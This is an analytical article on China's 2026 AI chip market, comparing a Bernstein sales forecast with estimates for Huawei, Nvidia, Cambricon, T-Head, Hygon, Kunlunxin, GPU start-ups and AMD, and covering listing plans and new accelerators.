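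Alibaba has several reasons to seek outside money. Its capital spending in the quarter to June was 67.7 billion yuan, 75% more than a year earlier, and it spent 44.7 billion yuan more than its operations brought in. T-Head's revenue at the March rate was about 2.5 billion yuan a quarter, so even if Alibaba had bought everything T-Head sold, those purchases would have equalled less than 4% of its capital spending. Alibaba had already tripled T-Head's registered capital in June, its first injection in more than three years (Cao, 2026, *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples capital amid AI hardware bet*).

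An independent listing may also help T-Head find customers who distrust its parent. According to Huxiu, some companies that compete with Alibaba or Baidu may not want to depend on a rival for computing power. Other companies need chips in their own data centres. Cambricon and Hygon have an advantage with both groups because they don't run large cloud businesses.

### Kunlunxin asks investors to buy chips

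Kunlunxin's plans for a listing are further along than T-Head's but harder to reconcile with its size. It filed to list in Hong Kong in January and began preparing in May for a second listing in Shanghai. In June, The Information, an American technology news site, reported that Kunlunxin was seeking a valuation of $50 billion in Hong Kong. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars.

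At $50 billion, Kunlunxin would be worth about 100 times its expected 2025 revenue. The market for new shares was favourable, as companies had raised nearly $44 billion through share sales in Hong Kong in the first half of 2026, according to *Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin is targeting a $50 billion Hong Kong IPO* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the valuation reflects investors' hopes for later years and is almost no guide to Kunlunxin's current market share.

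Kunlunxin reportedly attached an unusual condition to its listing plan, asking investors to order chips worth three to seven times the value of the shares they wanted. *Baidu subsidiary Kunlunxin seeks US$50B IPO valuation* (Hess, 2026) connects the request with competition among Chinese chipmakers.

Kunlunxin could hardly apply this condition to a whole share sale. If it sold 5% of the company for $2.5 billion, investors would have to order at least $7.5 billion of chips, more than ten times the $0.7 billion Bernstein expected it to sell in 2026. It may have applied the condition to only a few large investors, or let them spread their purchases over several years. These orders could raise its sales without showing that buyers preferred its chips, because some would be buying partly to get access to the shares.

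Kunlunxin has customers besides its parent, Baidu. Baidu remains the largest, according to trend.at's *Baidus KI-Sparte plant Börsengang mit 50 Mrd. Dollar* (2026). Tencent also buys Kunlunxin's chips, and ByteDance was considering them in June, according to the Thai news site RYT9's summary of a report by The Information. An order from ByteDance would matter most to Cambricon, which relies heavily on it as a buyer.

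Bernstein's forecast for Kunlunxin still looks reasonable. If the company keeps shipping chips at its first-half rate and its average price stays at the 2025 estimate, its revenue for the year will be about $0.7 billion. A newer chip or more sales to outside customers could raise that figure.

### The GPU start-ups and AMD

Moore Threads and MetaX have grown much faster than Bernstein forecast for the start-ups as a group. Moore Threads' revenue rose 147% in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times. That puts it at about 1.74 billion yuan, more than in all of 2025. MetaX's first-quarter revenue rose 75% to 562 million yuan, and it lost 99 million yuan, according to Peddie.

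A single quarter can be a poor guide to a start-up's year. Moore Threads had revenue of 780 million yuan in the first nine months of 2025, 702 million of it in the first half, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba clears public listing plan for chip unit T-Head* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was therefore less than 80 million yuan. In the fourth quarter, revenue rose to about 730 million. A delay to one or two large deliveries can cause a swing like this.

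Even with that uncertainty, Bernstein's remainder of about $1.1 billion for vendors it did not name looks low. If Moore Threads' revenue in the second half of 2026 matches the first, and MetaX keeps to its first-quarter pace, the two will take in about $860 million for the year. Enflame, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX would then only have to match their combined 2024 revenue, about $240 million at the newer exchange rate, for the five companies to reach $1.1 billion. All three have probably grown since. Enflame also gained access to more money in 2026, when it joined Moore Threads and MetaX on Shanghai's STAR Market.

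AMD has probably fallen far short of Bernstein's forecast of $3.0 billion. The company reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025 and expected about $100 million in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would sell $0.4 billion in the year, although one large approved order could raise that considerably.

IDC's count for the first half includes about 253,000 GPUs from AMD and the smaller Chinese vendors, which is hard to reconcile with AMD's low sales. Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX probably had combined revenue of about 3.3 billion yuan in that period, if Biren and Iluvatar CoreX only matched their 2024 pace. At MetaX's past average prices of 25,000 to 45,000 yuan per card, that revenue would equal 73,000 to 132,000 cards. AMD would have to have supplied the other 120,000 to 180,000, but $200 million in sales would cover only about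 17,000 MI308s at an assumed $12,000 each.

Either the start-ups sold many more cheap cards than these averages suggest, or IDC counts AMD cards that cost far less than the MI308. The second explanation would also fit IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia units in a half-year with no official H200 sales.

### Chips on sale and chips announced

Chinese vendors announced several new accelerators in 2026, but only some contributed to that year's sales. The table separates chips that customers could buy or use from those that, according to the latest reports, had not yet entered volume production.

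| Vendor | On sale or in use in 2026 | Planned or awaiting volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | Siyuan 590: SMIC 7-nanometre process, 80 GB of memory | Successor to the 590 |
| Hygon | Third-generation DCU | Fourth-generation DCU, with twice the performance |
| T-Head | Zhenwu 810E, with 96 GB of memory; Zhenwu M890 | Zhenwu V900, due in the first quarter of 2027 |
| Kunlunxin | P800, in clusters of up to 30,000 | M100, planned for 2026; M300, planned for 2027 |
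| MetaX | C600, in volume from June | – |

Alibaba Cloud sells customers access to large linked systems built with T-Head's M890. It uses them to run its own Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Running another company's leading model is a more demanding test than the photo sorting that T-Head's first AI chip did for Alibaba. Both tasks are inference, but Huxiu reports that Alibaba also trains its Qwen models on Zhenwu chips.

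The V900 is still mainly a plan. According to the technology site DoNews, Alibaba presented it in September with three times the computing power of the M890, links of 1,200 gigabytes a second and support for clusters of 500,000 cards. Those links would be about 70% faster than the 810E's. The cluster size is what the design should allow, and filling one such cluster would take nearly as many chips as T-Head had delivered in total up to April.

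Hygon's next DCU was closer to sale. In an October summary of brokers' research, 中财网 described the new flagship as about to enter mass production, and brokers expected it to raise average prices. Since mass production had not yet begun, the accelerator revenue in Hygon's nine-month accounts must have come from older models.

The new chips from T-Head and Hygon can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which saves memory. A model that takes up 70 gigabytes at eight bits per number needs only 35 at four, so a chip with the same memory bandwidth can also generate text up to twice as fast. The rounding can make a model less accurate, so engineers often keep its most sensitive parts at higher precision. For companies that struggle to buy fast memory, the saving may still be more useful than a similar gain in arithmetic speed.

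Software will affect how quickly customers adopt these chips. T-Head released the code for its SAIL programming tools only in July 2026, so outside developers have had little time to work with them.

### How the forecast compares with reported sales

The next table compares Bernstein's forecast with estimates based on the companies' own figures. Huawei's $12 billion is its sales target, and Nvidia's $2.4 billion covers only its licensed Hopper chips in the quarter to October. T-Head's figure includes all its products, and Hygon's is based on an assumed 60,000 yuan per DCU.

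| Vendor | Bernstein's forecast ($ billion) | Estimate for 2026 ($ billion) | Share of estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 12.1 | 12.0 | 56% |
| Nvidia | 2.0 | 2.4 | 11% |
| Cambricon | 2.1 | 2.0 | 9% |
| T-Head | 1.2 | 1.5 | 7% |
| Hygon | 2.0 (with Sugon) | 1.2 | 6% |
| GPU start-ups and Enflame | about 1.1 | 1.1 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3% |
| AMD | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2% |

The estimates add up to $21.3 billion, $2.9 billion less than Bernstein expected, and AMD accounts for nearly all of the difference. The smaller total raises every other vendor's share, so Huawei has 56% here with almost the same sales as in Bernstein's forecast. If Nvidia earned another $3 billion during the year from the weaker cards that IDC counts, the total would grow, Nvidia's share would rise to 22% and Huawei's would fall to 49%.

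Cambricon's share stays between 8% and 9% in these calculations, but its lead over T-Head and Hygon is less certain. T-Head would have an equal share if its revenue had grown by a third since March, and so would Hygon if its DCUs brought in about 95,000 yuan each.
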